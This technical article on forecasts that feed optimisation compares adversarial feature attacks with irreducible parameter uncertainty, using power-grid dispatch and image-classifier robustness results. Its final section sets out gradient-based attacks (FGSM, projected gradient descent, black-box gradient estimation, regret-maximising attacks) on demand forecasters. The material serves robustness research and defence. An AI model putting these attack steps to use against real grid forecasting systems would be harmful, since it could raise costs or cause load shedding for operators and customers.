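# Adversarial inputs and irreducible parameter uncertainty in forecasts that feed optimisation

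## How a forecast becomes a decision, and what can disturb it

Many organisations forecast a quantity, then use an optimisation program to compute the best course of action as if the forecast were right. Grid operators forecast electricity demand and then schedule power stations. Retailers forecast sales and then order stock. Operations researchers call this arrangement "predict-then-optimise". Its weakness is that the plan may be a poor one if the forecast is wrong.

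Two ways such a plan can fail each have their own body of research. Someone can tamper with the data going into the forecast, or, without any interference, demand, costs or equipment properties can differ from the values in the plan in ways that no forecast can remove. Some researchers train forecasting models against both with a single method that prepares for the worst case. Whether that is sensible depends on how each disturbance affects the decision, and so on the steps between the data and the final cost.

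### From features to realised cost

Electricity is a convenient example because every step is explicit. The forecaster starts from features, which are quantities observed before the decision. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) used the previous day's demand and temperature, the next day's temperature forecast, and markers for weekends and holidays. A neural network turned these into a forecast of demand for each of the next 24 hours. Demand is then a predicted parameter, meaning a value that the optimiser needs and a model supplies.

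The operator then decides how much each generator will produce, a step called dispatch. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (Xu and Teng, 2026) gives a simple version in which the operator minimises the total cost of generation subject to three constraints. Total output must equal total demand, each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and the flow on each transmission line must stay within the line's thermal limit. The forecast enters these constraints as the demand that output has to match.

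Real demand then arrives and differs from the forecast, so the operator needs a way to repair the plan. Xu, Wang and Teng (2023), in *E2E-AT*, model the repair as a second optimisation called redispatch. If the generators produce too little, the operator cuts off some customers, which engineers call load shedding; if they produce too much, storage absorbs the surplus. Shedding costs far more than storing, and storing costs far more than generating. The realised cost adds up all three. In symbols the chain is

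features x → forecast ŷ = f(x; θ) → decision z(ŷ) → realised cost C(z(ŷ), y)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the forecaster and y for the demand that actually occurs.

### Regret, and training to reduce it

A high bill does not by itself show that the decision was bad, because some days are expensive whatever the operator does. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the cost of the best decision available to someone who knew the true parameters. In the survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), *Decision-Focused Learning*, the definition amounts to

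regret = C(z(ŷ), y) − C(z(y), y)

with both costs measured under the true y.

Forecast errors of the same size can produce very different regret. Donti and colleagues set a penalty of 50 for each unit of shortage and 0.5 for each unit of excess, plus half the square of the gap. If an operator schedules the forecast amount, a forecast one unit too low incurs a penalty of 50.5 and a forecast one unit too high incurs a penalty of 1, although the squared forecast error is 1 in both cases. A perfect forecast incurs no penalty, so these penalties equal the regret.

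The ordinary way to train a forecaster ignores this difference. It picks the θ that minimises the average squared error over N past examples:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ)‖²

Decision-focused learning puts the optimiser inside the training loop and picks the θ that minimises the average realised cost:

(1/N) Σᵢ C(z(f(xᵢ; θ)), yᵢ)

The second term of the regret, the best achievable cost, drops out because it does not depend on θ, so minimising cost also minimises regret. Liu (2026) warns in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that this holds only when the true parameters are fully observed. If an adversary picks them in response to the decision, the best achievable cost also changes, so a forecaster that minimises the worst-case cost may not minimise the worst-case regret.

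Donti and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on grid data, using seven years to train and the following 1.75 years to test. The network trained to minimise squared error predicted demand more accurately, but the one trained on the scheduling task had a 38.6% lower task cost. Practitioners sometimes make a similar correction by hand. Xu and Teng report that operators in California may adjust load forecasts to secure more ramping capacity, the ability to change output quickly.

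Liu gives an example in which a more accurate forecast leads to worse decisions. A driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on a feature such as the weather. The best-fitting straight line makes the driver switch roads at a feature value of 4, although the correct switching point is about 1. A line that fits the data much worse gives the correct point. A straight line cannot follow the true curve, so training determines where the line is wrong. Liu notes that when the forecaster's family of models does contain the true relation, training to minimise prediction error can be more efficient, because training through the optimiser discards information.

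Decision-focused training also takes a lot of computation, because every pass over the data requires solving the optimisation problem again for every example. Most of the earlier power-system studies that Xu and Teng list used networks of 6 or 14 buses (the nodes of a grid) or no network at all. On a 118-bus grid with a 24-hour horizon, one pass took almost 39 minutes with standard software and about 10 minutes with their own.

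### What can vary

The first possible source of disturbance is the features. A temperature reading, for example, may be wrong, or someone may have changed it. Either way, the forecast and the decision change but real demand does not, so the operator makes the wrong plan.

Uncertainty in the predicted parameters has the opposite effect, leaving the plan unchanged while actual demand varies. The features are correct and the forecast may be as good as any could be, but demand still turns out higher or lower than predicted.

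The optimiser also uses parameters that the system does not forecast. It takes a nominal value for each and treats it as exact. Xu, Wang and Teng give as examples generators' production costs and the resistance and susceptance of transmission lines (susceptance governs how much power a line carries for a given difference in voltage angle between its ends). They call such parameters "unpredictable", which is a little strong. "Unpredicted" is safer, because whether a parameter is forecast depends on the design of the system. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (Xu, Chu and Teng, 2025) describes an operator who forecasts renewable generation but takes the load profile from another company. Load is an unpredicted parameter for that operator, although plenty of models forecast it.

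Writing φ for the unpredicted parameters and δ for a change in the features, the realised cost becomes

C(z(f(x + δ; θ)), y, φ)

The change δ can do harm only by changing the decision, while variation in y and φ can do harm after the decision is final. Training can make a forecaster less sensitive to a suspicious temperature, but it cannot make the forecaster respond to a line's true susceptance, which is not among its features. The forecaster's only protection against uncertain susceptance is to bias the forecast so that the resulting plan leaves more slack, much as the Californian operators do.

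### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty about y according to whether more data would reduce it. *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023) describes a distribution of possible parameters for each set of feature values. The spread of that distribution is aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible. Two Tuesdays with the same temperatures and the same demand the day before, for example, will still differ. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the forecaster has to estimate the distribution from limited data, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

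A Bayesian formula, which Xu, Chu and Teng apply to power systems, combines the two:

P(y | x, data) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | data) dθ

The first factor inside the integral represents aleatoric uncertainty, the scatter of demand around a given forecaster's prediction. The second represents epistemic uncertainty, the range of forecasters that are plausible given the data.

Uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the chosen features. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. For example, an operator who learns that a large factory will close on Thursday removes uncertainty that no amount of past temperature data could remove. The same applies to unpredicted parameters, since the optimiser may treat a line's susceptance as random only because nobody has measured it recently.

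Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that this pair of terms is too simple for the ways researchers use it. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and a model's own estimate of what will remain uncertain, and these can differ. The paper instead starts from a decision and its loss function, and defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects after taking the best action under current beliefs. This uncertainty splits into a part that further data should remove and a part that should remain. If the loss is squared error, the measure is the variance; other losses give other measures. The approach is appealing for forecasts that feed an optimiser, because the same scatter in demand matters much more when shortage costs a hundred times more than excess than when the two cost the same.

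In some problems, the scatter does not change the best decision. Liu shows that when the cost is linear in the uncertain parameters and the constraints are known, only the parameters' average given the features matters for minimising expected cost. Scatter still makes the actual outcome better or worse. The lopsided penalties in electricity scheduling break the linearity condition.

Irreducible variation also complicates regret. The benchmark in the definition above is a decision made with hindsight, so even an ideal forecaster will usually show some regret, because the outcome was unknown when the decision was made. Schutte and colleagues therefore separate this observed regret from expected regret, which compares a decision with the best one available to somebody who knew the distribution but not the outcome, and which is zero for an ideal forecaster. Training on either leads to the same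 forecaster if data are unlimited, but training on observed regret can fit noise when data are limited.

An attack fits neither category well. More records of ordinary days would not help the forecaster predict what an attacker will do next, so the uncertainty is not epistemic in the usual sense. It is not stable random variation either, because the attacker can study the forecaster and change tactics.

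### Preparing for the worst or for the average

Training methods that allow for disturbances mostly take one of two general forms. Let Lᵢ(θ, δ) be the loss on training example i, for instance the realised cost, when a disturbance δ strikes; from here on δ may alter features, parameters or both. The worst-case form picks the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ max { Lᵢ(θ, δ) : δ ∈ Δ }

where Δ, the uncertainty set, contains every disturbance the designer wants to guard against. The expected-loss form minimises

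(1/N) Σᵢ E( Lᵢ(θ, δ) ), with δ drawn from a distribution P.

Both come from old rules for choosing under uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the expected-loss rule to Ramsey and Savage, and the worst-case rule (minimax) to von Neumann and Wald.

The worst-case form requires a boundary on the disturbance but no probabilities. The expected-loss form requires probabilities, so a disturbance that almost never happens has little influence on it unless the damage is enormous. The worst-case form takes the maximum after θ is fixed, so the disturbance can differ for every example and be chosen to target the particular forecaster's weaknesses. In the expected-loss form, the distribution stays the same whichever forecaster the designer picks.

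The scheduling example shows how much the results of the worst-case and expected-loss rules can differ. This version keeps only the penalties of 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess, and assumes that demand can fall anywhere from 90 to 110 but exceeds 104 on just one day in a hundred. The worst-case rule schedules about 109.8, where the penalties at the two extremes of demand are equal and the penalty can never exceed 9.9. The expected-loss rule schedules about 104, the 99th percentile of demand. When demand is 100, the penalty is 4.9 under the worst-case schedule and 2 under the expected-loss schedule. When demand is 110, the penalties are 9.9 and 300.

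As long as Δ contains everything that P can produce, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the expected loss. Xu, Wang and Teng first write an expected-cost objective for the unpredicted parameters, then use this bound to justify replacing the expectation with a maximum. The step is valid, but the bound can be loose, and minimising a loose bound may protect against combinations of events that hardly ever occur.

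### Where a disturbance enters, and whether anyone chose it

Xu, Wang and Teng combine two disturbances but distinguish between them. An attack on the features presupposes a malicious party who can find the most damaging change, whereas the unpredicted parameters vary whether or not such a party exists. The two disturbances differ both in where they enter, through the forecaster's inputs or the optimiser's parameters, and in whether somebody chose them to do harm. All four combinations of entry point and intent occur.

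Hostile changes to inputs are the familiar case. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that altering the input temperatures by a few degrees made load forecasts deviate drastically. But Donti and colleagues used a forecast of the next day's temperature as one of their features, and weather forecasts are off by a few degrees even when nobody tampers with them. For parameters, Xu, Wang and Teng remark that the resistance and susceptance of lines can change "both intentionally and unintentionally", which gives an example for each of the remaining cells.

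| Where the disturbance enters | Nobody chose it to do harm | Somebody chose it to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (features) | The temperature forecast for the next day turns out wrong | An attacker shifts the temperature data by a few degrees |
| Parameters (predicted or unpredicted) | A line's susceptance drifts from its nominal value | A saboteur alters a line's susceptance |

The scatter of demand around its forecast belongs in the lower left cell too, with the drifting line.

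The usual contrast between adversarial inputs and irreducible parameter uncertainty compares the upper right cell with the lower left and omits the other two. The two cells differ in both the place of the disturbance and the intent behind it. If worst-case training suits the attacked temperatures and expected-loss training suits the drifting line, we cannot tell from this comparison whether the place or the intent is responsible.

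Where a disturbance enters and whether it is intentional seem to affect different choices. The point of entry determines what the training procedure has to disturb and whether the harm passes through the forecaster or bypasses it. Intent affects whether to use a maximum or an average over possible disturbances, because an attacker, unlike the weather, responds to the forecaster. A temperature that is three degrees too high produces the same forecast whether the error comes from a hacker or a poor weather model. The two sources differ in how often they produce such errors and whether the errors cluster on the days when they do the most damage.

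## Worst-case and random disturbances compared in a linear model

If an attacker and a faulty sensor can change the same features by the same amount, any difference in the damage must come from intent. A linear forecaster is simple enough to work out that difference exactly. It multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the products, so that ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. The residual r = y − ŷ is the forecast's error when nothing has disturbed the features, and the squared loss is r². If each feature changes by δⱼ, the forecast moves by Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ and the loss becomes

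(r − Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ)²

### Three disturbances and their losses

Suppose that an attacker may move each feature up or down by at most ε. Moving feature j can then shift the forecast by at most ε|wⱼ|. By raising the features with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, or the reverse, the attacker makes all the shifts push the same way. They add up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker chooses the direction that takes the forecast further from the outcome, which gives

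(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version in which the type of limit on the attacker determines how to measure the weights. For instance, if the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, then ‖w‖₂, the same measure applied to the weights, replaces ‖w‖₁.

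The formula assumes that the attacker knows the signs of the weights and whether the forecast will turn out too high or too low. The signs are enough to make the effects of the shifts add up, but the attacker also needs the direction of the error to push the forecast further from the outcome. An attacker who has to guess that direction is wrong half the time, so the expected loss is r² + ε²‖w‖₁², without the middle term.

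When the penalties for shortage and excess are very unequal, the attacker needs to know less about the forecast's existing error. Ribeiro and colleagues show that for any convex loss the worst case lies at one of the two ends of the range of possible shifts. Under the penalties used earlier, 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess, lowering the forecast as far as possible does more harm than raising it, unless the forecast was already too high by nearly as much as the attacker can move it.

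Now suppose that the changes are random errors, independent of each other, with mean zero and variance σ². When we expand the square and take the average, the product of r with the noise vanishes, and so do the products of different features' errors. What remains is

E(r − Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ)² = r² + σ²‖w‖₂²

Finally, leave the features alone and let the outcome vary instead. Demand turns out higher than expected by a random amount η, with mean zero and variance τ², whatever the features are. The expected loss is

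E(r + η)² = r² + τ²

The weights affect this expression only through r. No choice of weights changes τ².

### Where the protection has to come from

Training can therefore reduce the harm from either kind of input disturbance by shrinking the weights, though this usually increases the residuals on clean data. The operator has to hedge against outcome noise through the decision, because training cannot reduce the harm that noise causes.

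For example, let demand follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. A forecaster trained on squared error predicts 100, and would still predict 100 if the standard deviation were 15. Under the lopsided penalties, an operator who schedules 100 units faces an expected penalty of about 101. Scheduling about 111.7 units cuts this to 6.7. The extra margin needed grows in proportion to the standard deviation, and making the forecast less sensitive to temperature would not provide it.

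The constant τ² comes from squared loss. Applying decision-focused learning to the penalties themselves moves the hedge from the operator's schedule into the forecast. The forecaster then predicts about 111.7, which it can do by adding a constant to every prediction without changing any feature weights.

### Perturbations as penalties on the weights

Averaged over the training examples, the random-noise loss is the mean squared error plus σ²‖w‖₂², which is exactly the objective of ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. The attacker's loss resembles the objective of another standard method, the Lasso, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ instead and tends to set some weights to zero. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares adversarial training with both methods.

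Ribeiro and colleagues traced the weights on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. As the attacker's limit increased, the weights followed almost the same path as they did under a growing Lasso penalty. They prove that an adversarially trained solution also solves a Lasso problem when the outcomes are never negative, the features average zero and the weights are small enough. If the features are instead distributed symmetrically around zero, the two methods give approximately the same solution even when the other conditions fail.

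The two penalties treat averaging over sensors differently. One forecaster might rely on a single thermometer with weight 1, while another gives ten thermometers a weight of 0.1 each. Independent errors partly cancel across the ten, so ‖w‖₂² is 0.1 instead of 1 and the noise penalty is lower. But ‖w‖₁ is 1 for both forecasters, so an attacker who can alter all ten readings does as much damage as one who can alter the single reading. Averaging does help against an attacker who can alter only a few of the ten.

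The middle term of the attacker's loss, 2ε|r|‖w‖₁, has no counterpart in ridge regression or the Lasso. It makes the penalty heavier when residuals are large, so a statistician can choose ε without knowing the size of the outcome noise. The Lasso does require a rough estimate of the noise. When data are limited, the forecaster fits some of the noise by accident, which affects the weights, and noisier outcomes call for a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues show that setting ε in proportion to √(log p / n), for p features and n examples, gives the same guarantee on prediction error as a Lasso tuned to the true noise level.

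Adversarial training can thus help a forecaster learn from noisy outcomes, although it does not reduce the noise in the next outcome. An ε chosen for this purpose depends on the amount of data and is unrelated to what a real attacker could do to the features.

If the limit ε is above a threshold that depends on how strongly the features and outcomes are related, adversarial training sets every weight to zero. The forecast then ignores the features, so an attacker cannot influence it. If there are more features than examples and ε is small enough, adversarial training fits the training data exactly, including the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues observed an abrupt switch to exact fitting in simulated data with 60 examples and 200 features. Ridge regression, by contrast, approaches an exact fit only as its penalty shrinks to zero.

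### A forecaster with a hundred features

In a linear model with 100 features, each with weight 0.1, ‖w‖₁ is 10, so an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.05 can shift the forecast by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Independent errors spread uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 each have a variance of 0.05²/3. Since ‖w‖₂ is 1, they shift the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.05/√3, or about 0.029, so the worst-case shift is about 17 times the standard deviation of the random one.

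A forecast with a residual of 0.2 has a squared loss of 0.04. Random errors raise the expected loss to 0.0408, an increase of 2%, while the attack raises the loss to 0.49, about twelve times the original. Random errors could produce a shift as large as the attack's, but by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent errors, they produce even half of it in fewer than one in 100,000 draws. An attacker who controls ten of the features can shift the forecast by 0.05, which is more than the standard deviation of the shift from random errors in all hundred.

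With d equally weighted features, the worst shift grows in proportion to d and the standard deviation in proportion to √d. Their ratio is √(3d), which is 3.5 for four features, 17 for a hundred and 173 for ten thousand. For unequal weights the ratio is √3‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which falls as the forecaster relies on fewer features. If one feature carries all the weight, the ratio is 1.7, however many other features there are.

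Classifiers follow the same square-root rule. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that a random change to the input of a linear classifier must be about √d times as large as the smallest change an attacker could find to alter the assigned label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 features in which random noise has to be at least 15 times as large.

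Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker confined to m randomly chosen directions. The smallest change that succeeds is then √(d/m) times as large as it is for an unrestricted attacker. With 1% of the directions, it is ten times as large, which may still be too small to notice in an image. The results carry over to nonlinear classifiers with nearly flat boundaries between classes, and they gave accurate estimates for the neural networks in the paper's experiments.

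The square-root rule depends on errors cancelling, but those in weather data often do not. If a weather model misses a warm front, its forecasts for the whole afternoon are wrong in the same direction. For correlated errors, the term σ²‖w‖₂² becomes wᵀΣw, where Σ is the errors' covariance matrix. The table applies this to the same hundred features, assuming the same correlation between every pair of errors.

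| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the forecast's shift | Worst shift divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 17.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation. It also keeps the ratio below √(3/0.1), or about 5.5, however many features there are. With correlated errors, the signs of the weights also matter. If half the weights were 0.1 and half −0.1, an error common to all the features would cancel completely, although the attacker's worst shift would still be 0.5.

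### Neural networks trained on noise and on attacks

Neural networks are not linear, so whether they behave the same way has to be tested by experiment. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier's probabilistic robustness is the probability that it still classifies an image correctly after a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. Worst-case robustness requires the classification to stay correct under every permitted perturbation.

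*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks, seven image datasets and ten network designs. The table gives results for one design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. In training, perturbations could change each pixel value by up to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise training added one random perturbation to each image. Adversarial training added a perturbation found by ten steps of projected gradient descent, an iterative search for a harmful perturbation. To measure probabilistic robustness, the researchers drew 100 random perturbations for each test image.

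| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a strong suite of attacks | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Training on noise lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and improves robustness to noise, but it does not protect against attacks. Adversarial training improves robustness to both noise and attacks, but it lowers clean accuracy by eleven points. It also took about 30 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 3 seconds for noise training.

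The linear model suggests why adversarial training helps against random noise more than noise training helps against attacks. ‖w‖₂ never exceeds ‖w‖₁, so limiting an attacker's influence also limits that of random noise. But ‖w‖₁ can be up to √d times ‖w‖₂, so a forecaster that is insensitive to noise may still be very vulnerable to attack. Noise also provides a weak training signal, since in the hundred-feature example it adds just 0.0008 to the loss, while an attack adds 0.45.

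Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at random perturbations, because adversarial training already provides robustness to them "for free". This is less convincing given that adversarial training lowers accuracy on images without noise. Their probabilistic robustness figures cover only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying each figure by the clean accuracy gives, approximately, the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. For noise up to 0.03, this share is 93% after noise training and 84% after adversarial training. For noise up to 0.12, four times the level used in training, it is 66% after noise training and 80% after adversarial training.

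Even that lead depends on the kind of noise used in training. A network that Zhang and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise kept 93.3% clean accuracy and had a probabilistic robustness of 85.3% to uniform noise of up to 0.12. The product of these figures is about 80%, the same as for adversarial training. A designer who expects only random errors therefore has little reason to accept the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. If attacks are a real possibility, noise training cannot replace adversarial training, because attacks defeated the noise-trained network on practically every image.

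The contrast is probably weaker for most demand forecasters. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so in the linear model the worst shift can be up to 96 times the standard deviation. For 24 hourly temperatures with independent errors, the maximum is 8.5 times, and correlation between the errors would reduce it further. A perturbation also does no harm to a classifier's accuracy until it changes the label, whereas every small shift can make a demand forecast more costly.

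### Leaving out the rarest perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* an objective between the average and the worst case. The designer picks a tolerance ρ, say 1%. For each example, training minimises the smallest loss level that at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations exceed. At ρ = 0 this is practically the worst case, and at ρ = 1/2 it is the median. The paper argues that adversarial training gives up too much ordinary performance in order to handle a few rare perturbations. Planners in operations research have used the same idea since the 1950s in chance constraints, which must hold with high probability instead of always.

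For the hundred-feature forecaster with independent errors and a residual of 0.2, the average loss is 0.041 and the worst is 0.49, while 99% of perturbations give a loss below about 0.071. Ignoring the worst 1% of perturbations therefore moves the objective most of the way from the worst case to the average, because extreme shifts are very improbable. Even a tolerance of one in a million corresponds to a shift of only about 0.14, compared with the attacker's 0.5.

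Under a normal approximation to the noise, the 99% loss is roughly (|r| + 2.33σ‖w‖₂)². This has the same form as the attacker's loss, but with the random-noise norm, ‖w‖₂. In a linear model with many independent errors, training with a tolerance therefore still favours spreading weight over many features, which offers little defence against someone who can alter them all.

In practice, Robey and colleagues train on a related quantity, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction of sampled perturbations. They report that on CIFAR-10 their method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points in the share of images that withstood 99% of perturbations. Zhang and colleagues reran the comparison after concluding that the original code wrongly included images the network had misclassified from the start. Among correctly classified images, 92.6% met the 99% standard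 after this training, compared with 94.9% after training with plain uniform noise and 98.0% after adversarial training. Adjusted for clean accuracy as before, these figures become about 83%, 89% and 82% of all images. Plain noise training does better than conditional value-at-risk on both measures and takes a twentieth of the time. Training on conditional value-at-risk gave 33% accuracy under one standard attack, but accuracy fell to zero under stronger ones.

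Another approach tries to make adversarial training less extreme. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate harmful perturbations with a search that includes random steps, then give slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. They derive the method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, and training tries to raise that bound. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes.

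| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack | Probabilistic robustness, noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, probabilistic adversarial | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 54.5% | 22.5% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100, probabilistic adversarial | 53.5% | 17.5% | 59.8% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, while robustness to large random perturbations rises and resistance to attack falls. This looks like the trade-off between average and worst case that the linear model predicts, but the proposed explanation is doubtful because the perturbations are weighted almost equally. Each weight is proportional to exp(−0.001 × loss), so a loss of 10 reduces it by only 1% compared with a loss of zero. Removing the weighting left the CIFAR-100 result at 59.8%. On a larger network, the weighting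 appeared to raise the result from 64.0% to 67.1%, but that gain is hard to attribute to such small differences in weight.

How the perturbations are generated may matter more. Standard adversarial training limited each pixel's change to about 0.03, far below the noise scale of 0.2 in the test. The new method penalises distance from the original image but sets no hard limit, so the network may simply have trained on larger perturbations. The new method is also slow, taking about seven minutes per pass over CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor.

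All these methods require a distribution of perturbations, which designers rarely know. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the distribution, within a permitted family, under which the network does worst. The paper proves that the resulting robustness lies between the worst-case figure and the figure for any single distribution in the family. If the family contains every distribution within the limit, the least favourable one puts all its probability on the most harmful perturbation, and the average under that distribution equals worst-case robustness.

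To approximate that distribution, the researchers trained a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to cause as many errors as possible. For a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 (about 0.06) per pixel, probabilistic robustness was 97% under uniform noise and 76% under the learned noise. A simple three-step attack reduced accuracy to 3% of its value on clean images, and a stronger attack reduced it to zero. The method generates the learned noise as a coarse pattern and enlarges it to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels receive similar changes. The noise can also have a nonzero mean, which lets it shift images in a harmful direction on average. In the linear model, either property would stop errors from cancelling.

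The 76% is probably too optimistic as a lower bound. The family of noise distributions that can depend on the image includes those that don't, so its worst member should do at least as much damage as theirs. But in a comparison of several families at the same limit, robustness was 84% under image-dependent noise and 73% under image-independent noise. The search evidently missed the worst distribution in the more flexible family.

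## Attacks on the forecaster's inputs and training against them

An attacker needs only the signs of a linear forecaster's weights and the direction of its error to find the most harmful change to its inputs. Neural networks are harder to attack because their sensitivity to each feature varies with the input, so the attacker has to compute a new gradient for every example. The gradient lists how quickly the loss rises as each feature rises.

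### Raising the prediction error

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the prediction loss, such as the squared error. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear forecaster with squared error, the gradient entry for feature j is −2rwⱼ, and the step produces exactly the worst-case shift of ε‖w‖₁. For a neural network, the gradient may change direction before the step is complete.

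Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign(∇J(θ, x + δₖ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves any perturbation outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. If the limit is ε per feature, Π clips each change to between −ε and ε. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, used ten steps of about 0.13ε, so a feature that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit on the eighth step. The search can miss the worst perturbation. An exact search would find it and is possible for some networks, but takes far more computation.

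An attacker who strikes today does not know tomorrow's demand or price, and so needs a stand-in for y. Kortmann and Cramer use the forecaster's own undisturbed output with a little random noise added. Without the noise, the squared distance from that output would have a gradient of zero at the starting point, and the attacker would have no direction to follow. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, suggest estimating y from historical demand or from a substitute forecaster.

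An attacker who cannot see inside the network can still estimate the gradient one entry at a time, by raising a feature slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the two forecasts. This takes two queries per feature at every step.

### Raising the regret

An attacker who maximises the forecast error may do little damage to the decision. Suppose the penalties are again 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess, actual demand is 100, the forecast is 101 and the attacker can shift it by up to 4. Raising the forecast to 105 gives a squared error of 25 but a penalty of only 2.5, while lowering it to 97 gives a squared error of just 9 but a penalty of 150.

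A decision-focused attack therefore replaces J with the regret. As in training, the best achievable cost drops out, so the attacker only has to raise the realised cost, whose gradient has three factors:

∂C/∂x = ∂C/∂z · ∂z/∂ŷ · ∂ŷ/∂x

The first factor is how much the cost changes when the decision changes, and the second is how much the decision changes when the forecast changes. The last is the forecaster's sensitivity to its features, which the prediction attack also uses.

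Even when all three exist, the gradient can point away from the worst outcome. At a forecast of 101, the penalty increases as the forecast rises, so a gradient attack on the penalty would also end at 105 and miss the far worse outcome at 97. Starting the search from several random points makes this mistake less likely.

A more basic problem arises when the optimiser chooses between separate options, because the gradient the attack relies on can be zero. Mandi and colleagues give the example of an optimiser that can select only one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. If the forecaster predicts 2.6 and 2.9, the optimiser picks the right item and the regret is zero. A small change in either prediction doesn't alter the choice, so the derivative of the decision with respect to the predictions is zero. This makes the whole gradient zero, and the attack leaves the features unchanged,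 even though moving the predictions towards each other by just over 0.15 each would reverse the choice and raise the regret to 0.5. Wan and Liu (2026) point out in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* that the gradient is also zero almost everywhere for linear programs, because their solutions jump from one corner of the feasible region to another.

The remedy is to replace the jump with a slope. For the two items, the attacker can pretend that the optimiser takes a share s of the better item:

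s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ĉ₂ − ĉ₁)/τ))

where ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the predicted values and τ sets the amount of smoothing. The smoothed regret is 0.5(1 − s). With τ = 0.5 and the predictions above, it rises at a rate of 0.23 as the gap between the predictions narrows, so the attacker knows which way to push. The substitute is inaccurate, since it gives a regret of 0.18 where the true figure is zero. More smoothing lets the attacker detect a distant jump but distorts the regret further.

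Researchers developed such substitutes for training because gradient-based methods can't improve a forecaster where the regret is flat. Mandi and colleagues sort the gradient-based methods into four classes. The first differentiates the optimisation problem analytically, the second smooths it analytically, the third smooths it by averaging over random perturbations, and the fourth replaces the regret with a surrogate loss that has useful gradients.

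### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure:

1. Take a batch of examples and hold the forecaster's parameters θ fixed.
2. For each example, run projected gradient descent to find a harmful perturbation δ.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust θ slightly to lower the loss at x + δ, keeping the true outcome y as the target.
4. Take the next batch and search for new perturbations against the updated forecaster.

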